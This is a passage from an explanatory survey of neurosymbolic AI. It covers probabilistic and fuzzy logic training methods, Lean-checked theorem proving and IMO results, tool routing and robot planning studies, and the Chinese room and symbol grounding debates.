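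A circuit depends on the label but not on the images, so the program can reuse it. One-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. In the largest program that Manhaeve and colleagues tested, a simplified poker game, preparing a circuit took 1.3 seconds on average and evaluating an example took 0.05 seconds. For harder rules, the circuit can grow exponentially. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* found no existing compiler that can produce a usable circuit for 9×9 Sudoku.

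A system can approximate by simplifying the circuit for each rule, compressing the result when it combines circuits, or treating the rules as independent and multiplying their probabilities. Multiplying is the most common choice, and it can be badly wrong. Suppose three cells in a row must all differ, but each can hold only a 1 or a 2, with equal probability. Any two of them differ with probability 0.5, so multiplying the probabilities of the three pairwise rules gives 0.125. The true probability is 0, because three cells can't all differ when there are only two values. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* introduces methods that compress circuits while preserving the dependencies between rules. These methods produced estimates that were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods, and they improved learning on tasks whose rules interact closely.

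*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) searches through the assignments instead of building a full circuit. It fixes one symbol at a time and settles a whole group of assignments as soon as their outcome is certain. It can also stop early and give guaranteed bounds on the probability. In the digit example, suppose it has considered only the cases where the first image is 0. The pair 0 and 1 gives the right sum and has probability 0.56, while the pair 0 and 0 gives the wrong sum and has probability 0.24. The remaining 0.2 is undecided, so the true probability of the right sum lies between 0.56 and 0.76.

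### Semantic loss

DeepProbLog still needs its rules after training, to turn digits into sums. Other methods use rules only in the training loss. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) take the probability that a network's outputs satisfy a rule and add its negative logarithm to the usual loss. For the rule "exactly one of the two is true" and outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the extra loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. Training to reduce this extra loss raises the 0.9 and lowers the 0.2.

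Training a network on the rule that each image shows exactly one digit requires no labels, so the network can also learn from unlabelled images by favouring a single answer for each. When only 100 images of handwritten digits were labelled, adding the rule raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. It made almost no difference when all the images were labelled (99.34% without the rule and 99.36% with it).

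Xu and colleagues also trained a network to find shortest paths on a small grid, with a rule that the chosen edges must form a path between the two given points. The rule raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. The remaining 30% broke the rule because a penalty during training does not stop the finished network from breaking it. Guaranteeing compliance requires a separate check or correction at run time. Such a correction may also provide much of the benefit. *Casper* (2026) describes a layer that forces outputs to satisfy a constraint, and reports that adding the layer only after training produced most of its improvement on a digit-sum task.

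Semantic loss also has the same counting problem as DeepProbLog, since it calculates the same kind of probability.

### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic avoids the counting by giving each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replacing the logical operators with simple arithmetic. In one common version, "a AND b" is ab and "a OR b" is a + b − ab. The digit example then comes to 0.56 + 0.06 − 0.56 × 0.06, or about 0.59. This is lower than the correct 0.62 because the formula for OR subtracts an overlap that can't occur here, since the two readings exclude each other.

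The result can also depend on how the rule is worded. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first" has a truth value of 0.73, while the equivalent rule "at least one, and not both" has a value of 0.75. Semantic loss is based on 0.74 for both wordings. When Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of their exactly-one rule, neither was useful for training, because one had a value of 1 whatever the network's outputs and the other stayed too close to 1.

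*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) applies fuzzy logic to digit addition. Its rule is that there exist two digits with the right sum such that the first image shows one and the second shows the other. It computes "there exist" as a generalised mean, which is the plain average when the setting p is 1 and moves towards the maximum as p increases. For the values 0.56 and 0.06, this gives 0.31 when p = 1, 0.40 when p = 2 and 0.50 when p = 6.

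Starting with p = 2 produced poor results, because it gives the most weight to whichever combination the untrained network rates highest. Training worked when p stayed at 1 or rose gradually to 6. But an average is a strange interpretation of "there exist", since a single true case should be enough. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, found the same conflict more generally. Many well-known fuzzy operators were unsuitable for gradient descent. For example, the Łukasiewicz version of AND is a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. For 0.2 and 0.3 it gives 0, and small changes to either number leave it at 0, so there is no gradient to train on. The combinations of operators that trained best no longer satisfied the usual laws of logic.

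### How much do the rules help?

These distortions did little harm on digit addition. The table shows the percentage of correct sums for DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the ordinary image network that Manhaeve and colleagues used as a baseline.

| Task | Training examples | Image network | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
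| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| One-digit numbers | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% | not tested |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% | 88.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% | not tested |

The small lead for Logic Tensor Networks means little, because its figures average the best 10 of 15 runs. About one run in five got stuck at the start. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), a newer system, scored 94.6% and 94.2% in two configurations with 3,000 examples, averaged over 15 runs.

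The baseline has to learn the 199 possible sums of two-digit numbers as unrelated categories, whereas DeepProbLog only has to learn ten digits, which it can reuse. After its network was trained on one-digit sums, DeepProbLog needed only a new rule, and no further training, to get 93.4% of two-digit sums right. It was also much less affected by wrong labels, scoring 92.9% against the baseline's 52.7% after Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 60% of the labels for one-digit sums with random numbers.

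These comparisons are a bit lopsided, since DeepProbLog was given the rule for addition and the baseline had to learn it. They show that a correct rule helps a great deal when labels are scarce, but they provide little evidence about whether the combination beats a large neural model. The baselines were small networks trained from scratch, while current multimodal models can read handwritten digits and add them without task-specific training.

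### Must the symbolic part be differentiable?

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) summarises discussions at an October 2026 workshop of CNRS, the French national research organisation. It rejects three common beliefs: that the symbolic part must be differentiable, that symbolic concepts must be independent, and that neurosymbolic methods cannot scale.

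Differentiability seems necessary because gradient descent needs slopes, but many solvers don't provide useful ones. For example, a route planner usually returns the same route after a small change in one road's travel time, so the slope is zero. At the point where the route changes, the slope is undefined.

One solution is to have the solver work out labels for the symbols. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) calculates the probability of each symbol given the final answer. In the digit example, the first image had a 0.8 probability of being a 0. Given that the sum is 1, this rises to 0.56/0.62, or 0.903, leaving 0.097 for a 1. The network then trains on these two numbers as if they were ordinary labels. The slopes are −0.903/0.8 = −1.13 and −0.097/0.2 = −0.48, the same as before. Seibt and colleagues prove that the slopes always match when the solver's probabilities are exact.

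This method needs only the solver's output, so it works with any solver that can supply these probabilities. It can also take less time and memory. On sums of 100-digit numbers, training took 8.5 minutes and peaked at 35.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 36.3 minutes and 90.6 gigabytes when the gradients also had to pass through the same inference procedure.

Abductive learning also produces labels, but by using logic to correct the network's readings. Suppose the network reads both images as 0 and the label is 1. The reasoner searches for a change that makes the readings consistent with the rules, such as turning the less certain 0 into a 1, and the network trains on the corrected digits.

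Surrogate-gradient methods instead call the solver several times with slightly altered inputs and use the differences between the answers in place of a slope. Seibt and colleagues compared one such method, I-MLE, with their own, EM-NeSy, on pictures of video-game maps. The network has to estimate how hard each square is to cross, but the training data show only the easiest route. On 30×30 maps, I-MLE scored 93.4% after 228 minutes of training. A version of EM-NeSy that uses random sampling took 8 minutes and averaged 69.6%, but with a standard deviation of 36 points.

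The workshop paper is right about differentiability, although its main examples are EM-NeSy and DPNL, which two of its authors helped to write. A comparison by Valentin and colleagues also gives some support. They trained networks to identify plants from photographs of leaves, with a fixed decision tree as the symbolic part. REINFORCE, a much older method that samples symbols and checks the result, scored 79.6%, against 80.8% for exact inference. But that task has at most 120 combinations of symbols, and sampling gets harder when few combinations satisfy the rules.

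The quality of the solver's answers matters a great deal. When Seibt and colleagues kept only the single most probable combination of digits, accuracy on four-digit sums fell from 92.5% to 33.4%. A standard approximation failed completely on 9×9 Sudoku.

### Must the symbols be independent?

The calculation of 0.62 treated the two images as independent, since it multiplied their probabilities. If both images are too smudged to read and the label is 1, the digits are equally likely to be 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. Independent outputs can't represent this. If each digit has a probability of 0.5, then 0 and 0 has a probability of 0.25, and so does 1 and 1, even though the label rules out both. The loss reaches 0 only if the network becomes certain of one reading, although nothing in the images supports that certainty. Such false confidence is also relevant to reasoning shortcuts, in which a system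 gives correct answers using symbols that don't mean what its designers intended.

Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a modelling choice. DeepProbLog's rules can make concepts depend on a shared cause, and several other frameworks let symbols depend on each other directly. They accept that the problems with uncertainty are real wherever a system assumes independence. Much of current practice does, including DPNL, semantic loss and the usual program for digit addition. The belief is therefore wrong about the field as a whole but fairly accurate about many of its best-known systems.

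### Can the methods scale?

Valentin and colleagues tested several systems on sums of longer numbers, with similar training for each. One of them, A-NeSI, uses an additional neural network to approximate the symbolic inference.

| System | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0% | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.2% | timed out |
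| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 72.3% |
| A-NeSI, "explain" version | 89.5% | 77.1% | 65.8% | 70.2% |

Exact DPNL needed 0.03 seconds of reasoning per example for two-digit numbers and 6.1 seconds for four-digit ones. At eight digits, the version of DPNL that stops early varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points, and A-NeSI was more than 50 times faster. A-NeSI also does much better with longer training. Its developers reported 92.6% for four-digit numbers, and its score rises at eight digits because all systems were trained for longer there.

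Seibt and colleagues used the structure of addition to perform exact inference on 100-digit numbers, although it seems infeasible beyond a few digits from this table. When numbers are added column by column, as children learn to do, only the carry connects one column to the next. Each column then has 200 combinations (two digits with ten possible values each, and a carry of 0 or 1), which makes 20,000 for the whole sum instead of 10²⁰⁰.

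Their accuracy was 92.5% for four-digit numbers, 74.9% for 15-digit numbers and 9.2% for 100-digit numbers. Almost all of this drop comes from misread digits. *NeSyCat Torch* points out that a network that reads each digit with 99% accuracy reads all the digits of two N-digit numbers correctly with probability 0.99²ᴺ. That comes to 92%, 74% and 13% for the three lengths.

Each cell in a 9×9 Sudoku interacts with 20 others, so the puzzle has no equivalent of the carry in addition. Valentin and colleagues tested systems on judging whether a grid of handwritten digits was valid, where guessing scores 50%. Exact DPNL scored 91.2% on 4×4 grids but timed out on 9×9 grids. The version that stops early scored 75.7% on 9×9 grids, using a digit reader that had already been trained separately. An ordinary image network scored about 51% on both sizes.

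Marra and colleagues say that scaling depends on the problem's structure and the accuracy it requires, and the results support this. Their most impressive example is protein design, where approximate methods can train on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. Either someone has to find a structure like the carry in arithmetic, or the system has to approximate. An approximation may be good enough to train a network but too loose to certify the trained network's behavior.

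## Do neural models work better with symbolic search, tools and checkers?

The digit-reading systems pair a small network with rules for a single task. Large language models use symbolic software much more widely, and Marra and colleagues call symbolic methods "already central" to the development of the leading models. During training, symbolic software can score a network's attempts, giving the network scores to learn from. During use, the network can call the software as a tool to calculate, search or plan. Afterwards, the software can certify a finished answer, however the network found it.

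Success at one of these jobs doesn't imply success at the others. A network trained on a proof checker's scores can still write a faulty proof when nobody runs the checker. A tool can return a correct answer to a query that doesn't match the problem. A certificate makes one answer trustworthy but doesn't make the network better at finding others.

### How AlphaProof learns from a proof checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a symbolic program, Lean, for search, as a tool and as a checker. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a user writes a theorem as a precise statement and a proof as a series of instructions. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from its axioms, definitions and earlier theorems.

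For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even could go like this:

1. Write the numbers as 2m and 2n. Lean displays what remains to prove, which is that some whole number k satisfies 2m + 2n = 2k.
2. Propose k = m + n. What remains is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
3. Call Lean's algebra routine, which confirms that the two sides are equal and completes the proof.

Proposing k = mn in the second step would leave 2m + 2n = 2mn to prove, and the algebra routine would fail. Lean detects the error but doesn't supply the correct value. Hard problems have a huge number of possible steps, few of which lead to a proof, so AlphaProof uses a language model to suggest which to try.

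Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training loop:

1. A version of Google's Gemini model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof's language model proposes steps, and the system searches through them for a proof or a disproof.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. The language model trains on each proof that Lean accepts, which prepares it for harder problems.

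The learning method comes from AlphaZero, an earlier system that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

Lean makes up for a shortage of training data. People have written very little formal mathematics, and a model that learns from ordinary mathematical writing can produce arguments that look right but aren't. With Lean checking its proofs, the system can generate its own examples and keep only the correct ones. Mistranslating a problem into Lean does little harm at this stage, because the result is still a statement the system can try to prove or disprove.

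People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, into formal language by hand, because a mistranslation would mean solving the wrong problem. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Its language model suggests extra points to draw, and its symbolic engine works out what follows from them. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

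AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but spent up to three days on the others, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours each. AlphaProof kept learning during the contest by generating variations of a problem and training on the proofs it found until it could prove the original.

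### Mathematics without a checker

A year later, Google got a better result without Lean. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 35 points. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, explored several solutions in parallel, and finished within the students' time limit. OpenAI's model solved the same five problems, and Willison (2025) notes that neither company used Lean in its attempt.

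Symbolic software may still have helped in training. Luong and Lockhart mention reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, but don't say what scored the model's attempts. The IMO confirmed that the solutions were correct and complete, but did not examine the system that produced them.

ByteDance Seed (2025) tried the same six problems with Seed Prover, a system built on Lean. It scored 30 points after three days and completed proofs of the first five problems after a longer search. The formal and informal approaches therefore each solved five problems, but the formal one was much slower. However, the contest was a poor test of which approach can solve harder problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved.

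By 2026 the contest had become too easy to show which systems were best. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports perfect scores for models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. An investor who gave the problems to four other leading models said they all got full marks too.

The strongest evidence for reasoning in ordinary language comes from research mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He had found arrangements in which the number grows slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The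 mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner, with no special training for mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) says that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The nine mathematicians also worked out a simpler version of the proof and checked it themselves.

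| Result | Scoring in training | Tool during use | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, IMO 2024 | Lean | Lean, with a search over proof steps | Lean |
| Seed Prover, IMO 2025 | Reinforcement learning with Lean | Lean | Lean |
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO 2025 | Unclear | No Lean | None; people graded the proofs |
| OpenAI's model, unit distance problem, 2026 | Unclear | No added proof search | Lean, which others applied afterwards |

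Neural models can find deep proofs without symbolic search, but symbolic search may still help. Nobody has tested this by giving the same model the same problems and computing budget with and without Lean.

### What a certificate covers

The Lean certificate for the unit distance result came eight days after OpenAI's announcement. Logical Intelligence's *Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes how the company's proving system, Aleph Prover, turned the disproof into a form that Lean could check. The formalization contributed nothing to the discovery, but it lets readers be confident that the theorem is true without having to trust the model or follow the algebraic number theory.

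The reader still has to understand the theorem's formal statement. The package *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, which checks one such proof, puts everything a person needs to review in a single file, which defines what it means to count unit distances and states the theorem. If the definition and statement are right, a successful run confirms that the code proves the theorem from three standard axioms, so nobody has to read the proof's code.

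That file matters because two different theorems can both pass as "the disproof of Erdős's conjecture". Erdős guessed that the number of pairs never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* contains a Lean proof that this guess is wrong for every C, based on a one-page argument by L. Alpöge. But the term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so exceeding it is easier than exceeding a fixed δ. OpenAI's theorem therefore implies Alpöge's, but not the reverse. Lean certifies both, so readers have to compare the theorems' statements to see which is stronger.

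Lean also needs definitions for everything in a statement, and its library has large gaps. In December 2025, *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* (Zheng, 2025) pointed Lean users to a new result on the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, replied that he could only just state the main theorem of his 30-year-old PhD thesis with the library's definitions, and was far from being able to state its main intermediate results. AI systems can write missing definitions, but a person then has to check that those definitions mean the right thing.

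Experts can check a machine-made proof of one famous problem, but they won't write a companion paper for each of a thousand such proofs, so certificates will probably matter more as models produce more proofs.

### Choosing the right solver on a Raspberry Pi

The mathematical results come from different models with different budgets, so they can't isolate what a symbolic part adds. A September 2026 study by Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, comes closer. They ran a small language model, Phi-4-mini, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and tested it on 25 problems in each of four categories: arithmetic, algebra, logic and everyday word problems. With at most 30 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, the model got 37.3% right by itself.

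The system identifies the type of each problem before using the language model. It replaces each word, number or operator with one of 12 categories, so "calculate 4 + 3" becomes "command, number, operator, number", and passes the sequence to a set of finite automata, one for each type of problem. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts the sequence if it ends in the right state. The system sends arithmetic, algebra and logic problems to exact solvers and only word problems to the language model.

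An algorithm called L* built the automata using queries about whether particular sequences belonged to a type, then tested each candidate automaton on 40 labelled problems. The language model answered some of the queries.

Sadhu and colleagues compared this router with several agents based on the same language model. The strongest, Program-of-Thought, writes a Python program for every problem. Another, the tool-calling agent, can use the router's solvers but has to choose between them itself.

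| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, 512 tokens for word problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98.3% |
| Router, 30 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% |
| Program-of-Thought | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% |
| Tool-calling agent | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% |

The router scored 98.3% overall and Program-of-Thought scored 72.0%, but 21 of the 26 points between them come from the logic problems. The router had a logic engine designed for the format of those problems, while Program-of-Thought had to translate each set of facts and rules into Python. On the other three types of problem, the router's average lead was about 7 points.

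The tool-calling agent is a better comparison because it had the same solvers. It often failed to call the logic engine, and it wrote malformed calls to the algebra solver. The router made no such mistakes and led by 19 points even in its 30-token version. A model with 3.8 billion parameters is bad at deciding when to use a tool. Leading models are much better at it, so the gap would probably be smaller for them.

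The routing was also easy. A simple hand-written classifier sorted the test problems perfectly too, which suggests that the four types look very different from each other. The most accurate version of the router used more energy than Program-of-Thought, at 141.3 milliwatt-hours per problem compared with 94.7. The 30-token version used only 33.1, but it got most of the word problems wrong.

### A robot with a planner

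In *The Price Is Not Right* (2026), Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, mostly at Tufts University, compared two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm on a version of the Towers of Hanoi. The robot has to move a stack of blocks to another platform, one at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. Three blocks take 7 moves and four take 15.

One system was π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), a type of neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking blocks, none of which showed a complete game. People labelled the transitions between arrangements of blocks, and a solver derived planning rules from those labels. When the hybrid runs, a symbolic planner chooses the moves, a vision network finds the blocks,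 and small neural networks carry out each movement.

They also tested a second version of the VLA that received a correct plan, one instruction at a time.

| | VLA | VLA with a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

A VLA given a perfect plan never finished the puzzle (middle column), so poor planning may not fully explain the VLA's failures. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of them to inaccurate movement, and a rough calculation supports this. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, seven in a row succeed with probability 0.87⁷, or about 38%, close to the VLA's 34%. For the hybrid, 0.99⁷ is about 93%, close to its 95%. Failures tended to come early in the game, so the moves weren't independent, but small errors in movement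 seem able to account for most of the gap on three blocks.

The same calculation predicts a success rate of about 12% for the VLA on four blocks, but the VLA scored 0%. It appeared to repeat the three-block solution, which starts by putting the top block on a different platform than the four-block solution does. The hybrid's planner did make a difference here, because it works out a new sequence of moves for any number of blocks.

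A language model might do the planning instead. Given pictures of the start and the goal, GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 84% of cases and an invalid one in the rest, while two small open models never produced a valid plan. These failures are weak evidence that a robot needs a symbolic planner, because GPT-5 dates from 2025 and is well behind current models. The roughly 80-fold difference in training energy is harder to dismiss.

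### Grid puzzles and an ensemble

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system works out rules it has never seen. In the first two versions, each puzzle gives two to six examples of a hidden rule changing one coloured grid into another, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance, and there are too few examples for ordinary training. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, usually combine two or more rules.

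*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. It searches for programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids, favouring short, accurate ones. Hand-written detectors suggest where to look by picking out patterns that people notice easily. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each, at a cost of $0.000035.

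*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 ARC contest, scored 24.03% on a private set of puzzles. Case and Danger combined NVARC with AlexNot and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone.

The gain suggests that the two systems solve partly different puzzles. Its size is uncertain because the scores may come from different sets of puzzles. A second neural system might also have helped just as much, and an ensemble integrates its systems only very loosely. Contest entries run on limited hardware, so none of these scores measures the leading commercial models, which can use far more computing power.

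ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, uses small video games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize reports that the top entry at the contest's first milestone in mid-2026 was a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python.

### When symbolic parts are expensive

On the Raspberry Pi, the arithmetic solver took about a millisecond, compared with six seconds for the language model. AlexNot also needed very little computation. But a symbolic component that searches through many possibilities can be the slowest part of a system. In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed six hybrids and found that symbolic and probabilistic reasoning took 35% to 64% of the running time.

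In AlphaGeometry, the symbolic part did 19.3% of the arithmetic operations but took 63.8% of the time. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying the large, regular grids of numbers that neural networks use, but logical search jumps unpredictably around memory, which leaves much of the chip idle. Wan and colleagues designed hardware for this kind of reasoning, with speedups of 12 to 50 times. They also found that hybrids were consistently more accurate than plain language models of similar size.

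### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a task into a system. This helps at first but later holds the system back, and a more general method with more computing power overtakes it. Sutton's examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as two general methods that keep improving with more computation.

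In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks should recognise patterns and classical AI should help with planning and reasoning. He cites the Tufts study as evidence that neural models work fine on small versions of a puzzle and break down on larger ones. The four-block result fits this description, but the three-block result doesn't. The VLA failed two times out of three on the three-block puzzle, which was in its training data, mostly because of clumsy movement.

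AlphaProof is compatible with both Marcus's and Sutton's views. It uses explicit rules of logic that people wrote into Lean, as Marcus would recommend, but it found its own proof strategies through search and learning, which is the approach Sutton favors. Sutton's essay argues against building in human knowledge of a task, and a system can use explicit symbols without much of that knowledge. AlexNot's hand-written pattern detectors are closer to what he argues against.

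Recent IMO results support Sutton's claim that the benefit of built-in knowledge fades as computation gets cheaper. In 2024, Google's best result required Lean, human translators and up to three days of computation. In 2025, a more general model did better without any of them. Few people have Google's resources, and a robot trained on 50 demonstrations needs whatever structure its designers can supply. This is consistent with Sutton's view, since he accepted that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

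The better reply to the bitter lesson is that it is a good argument against hand-written strategies but a poor one against checkers, because some symbolic parts would still be useful if the network were stronger. More training would probably remove the need for a router on top of a language model, because the model would learn when to call each solver. But a calculator would still be worth using, because it gives exact answers for almost no energy. Proofs would also still need checking, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but each one is harder for people to find.

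### Does a code interpreter count?

Many arguments about whether hybrids are winning depend on whether a language model that calls a code interpreter counts as a hybrid. If it does, as in Kautz's classification, hybrids are already widespread and the dispute with Sutton is mostly over. Under the stricter definition that Mättas and colleagues use, the answer depends on whether a Python interpreter is a reasoner. That is debatable, because the interpreter executes each instruction exactly, but the network determines which instructions to write.

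The definition of "neurosymbolic" can change how an experiment should be interpreted. In Program-of-Thought, a language model writes Python for an interpreter to run. If that counts as neurosymbolic, the Raspberry Pi study compared two hybrids, and its result of 98.3% against 72.0% is evidence about whether a fixed classifier or the model should choose the tool, not about whether hybrids beat neural networks. If using an interpreter doesn't count, Program-of-Thought is a neural baseline, and the same scores are evidence for hybrids.

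Some of these results depend on the symbolic part more than others. AlphaProof could not train without Lean, because Lean determines which proofs it learns from. When Sadhu and colleagues added the arithmetic solver, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 48% to 100%. OpenAI's disproof would still stand without Lean, because mathematicians had already checked it.

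## Why would symbols need a non-symbolic link to the world?

Lean can certify a proof about points and distances without having any connection to points or distances. Only the people who read the theorem know what the words stand for. The rule "if X has feathers, X is a bird" depends on its readers in the same way. A machine that applies the rule to a real animal, without a person entering the facts, needs something besides the rule to connect the word "feathers" with feathers. Philosophers reach this conclusion by thinking about meaning, and engineers by trying to write programs that see. People often conflate the two arguments, although they support different claims.

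### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story. The philosopher John Searle replied with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

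Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which shapes to send out when other shapes come in. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in stories and questions, and they read what he sends back as answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer that follows the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

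One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that he is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer relies heavily on intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by David Cole that counts against it. Suppose each neuron in your brain were conscious and could think only in Chinese. The neurons' failure to understand English would not show that you don't understand it, so a component's lack of understanding is poor evidence about the whole.

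Another reply is to put the computer in a robot that can see and move, so that its symbols have causal relations to the things they stand for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle answered by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors, but he still sees only shapes. The camera's output reaches him already turned into symbols. A robot could also keep the image itself, which might matter for the reason given next.

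### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad put Searle's worry in a form that engineers could work on. He counted something as a symbol system only if its rules are explicit and someone can interpret the whole system, part by part, as being about something. A thermostat that switches on the heating below 70 degrees isn't a symbol system, because no part of it contains that rule in explicit form.

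Harnad asks you to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads to more entries. He thought this would be difficult for someone who already had a first language and impossible for someone who had none. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A symbol system handles its symbols only by their shapes.
2. The shape of a symbol is arbitrary, so it doesn't reveal what the symbol stands for.
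3. A definition inside the system connects a symbol only to other symbols.
4. Following definitions therefore never leads to the things that the symbols stand for.
5. The words in a person's head do stand for things, without an outside reader to interpret them.
6. So something other than symbols must connect at least some of those words to things, and thinking can't consist only of manipulating symbols.

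The fourth step is the most open to question, because a dictionary contains more information than it seems to. The entry "dax: a wug with feps" could mean that a zebra is a horse with stripes, but also that a leopard is a cat with spots. A second entry, "wug: an animal that people ride", makes the leopard reading much less likely. With enough entries, very few sensible readings may remain. But this works only for a reader who already knows about horses and leopards and can compare the pattern of entries with patterns in the world. Harnad similarly argued that scholars can decipher ancient scripts because they already have a first language and experience of the world.

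The link can be small, though. *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* gives the hypothetical example of a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, a script that nobody can read. The book is nearly useless by itself, but one short text in both Linear A and English would make all of it readable. So even if the dictionary argument is sound, it doesn't show that every word needs its own connection to the world. The central question about language models is how much of the connection they could recover from text alone.

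Harnad also limited his conclusion in a footnote that later discussions often leave out. He wrote that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for theories of the mind and not for AI in general. If a purely symbolic program did everything its builders wanted, they would have no reason to require that its symbols mean anything to the program. For AI, he suggested only that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

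### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad's remedy is a hybrid system that builds up from the senses in four steps:

1. It forms an iconic representation, an analogue copy of what an object projects onto its sensors, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. By laying one copy over another and measuring the mismatch, it can judge how alike two horses look.
2. It filters the copies into a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things it might confuse with them. The unfiltered copies can't do this job, because there are too many of them and those of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys.
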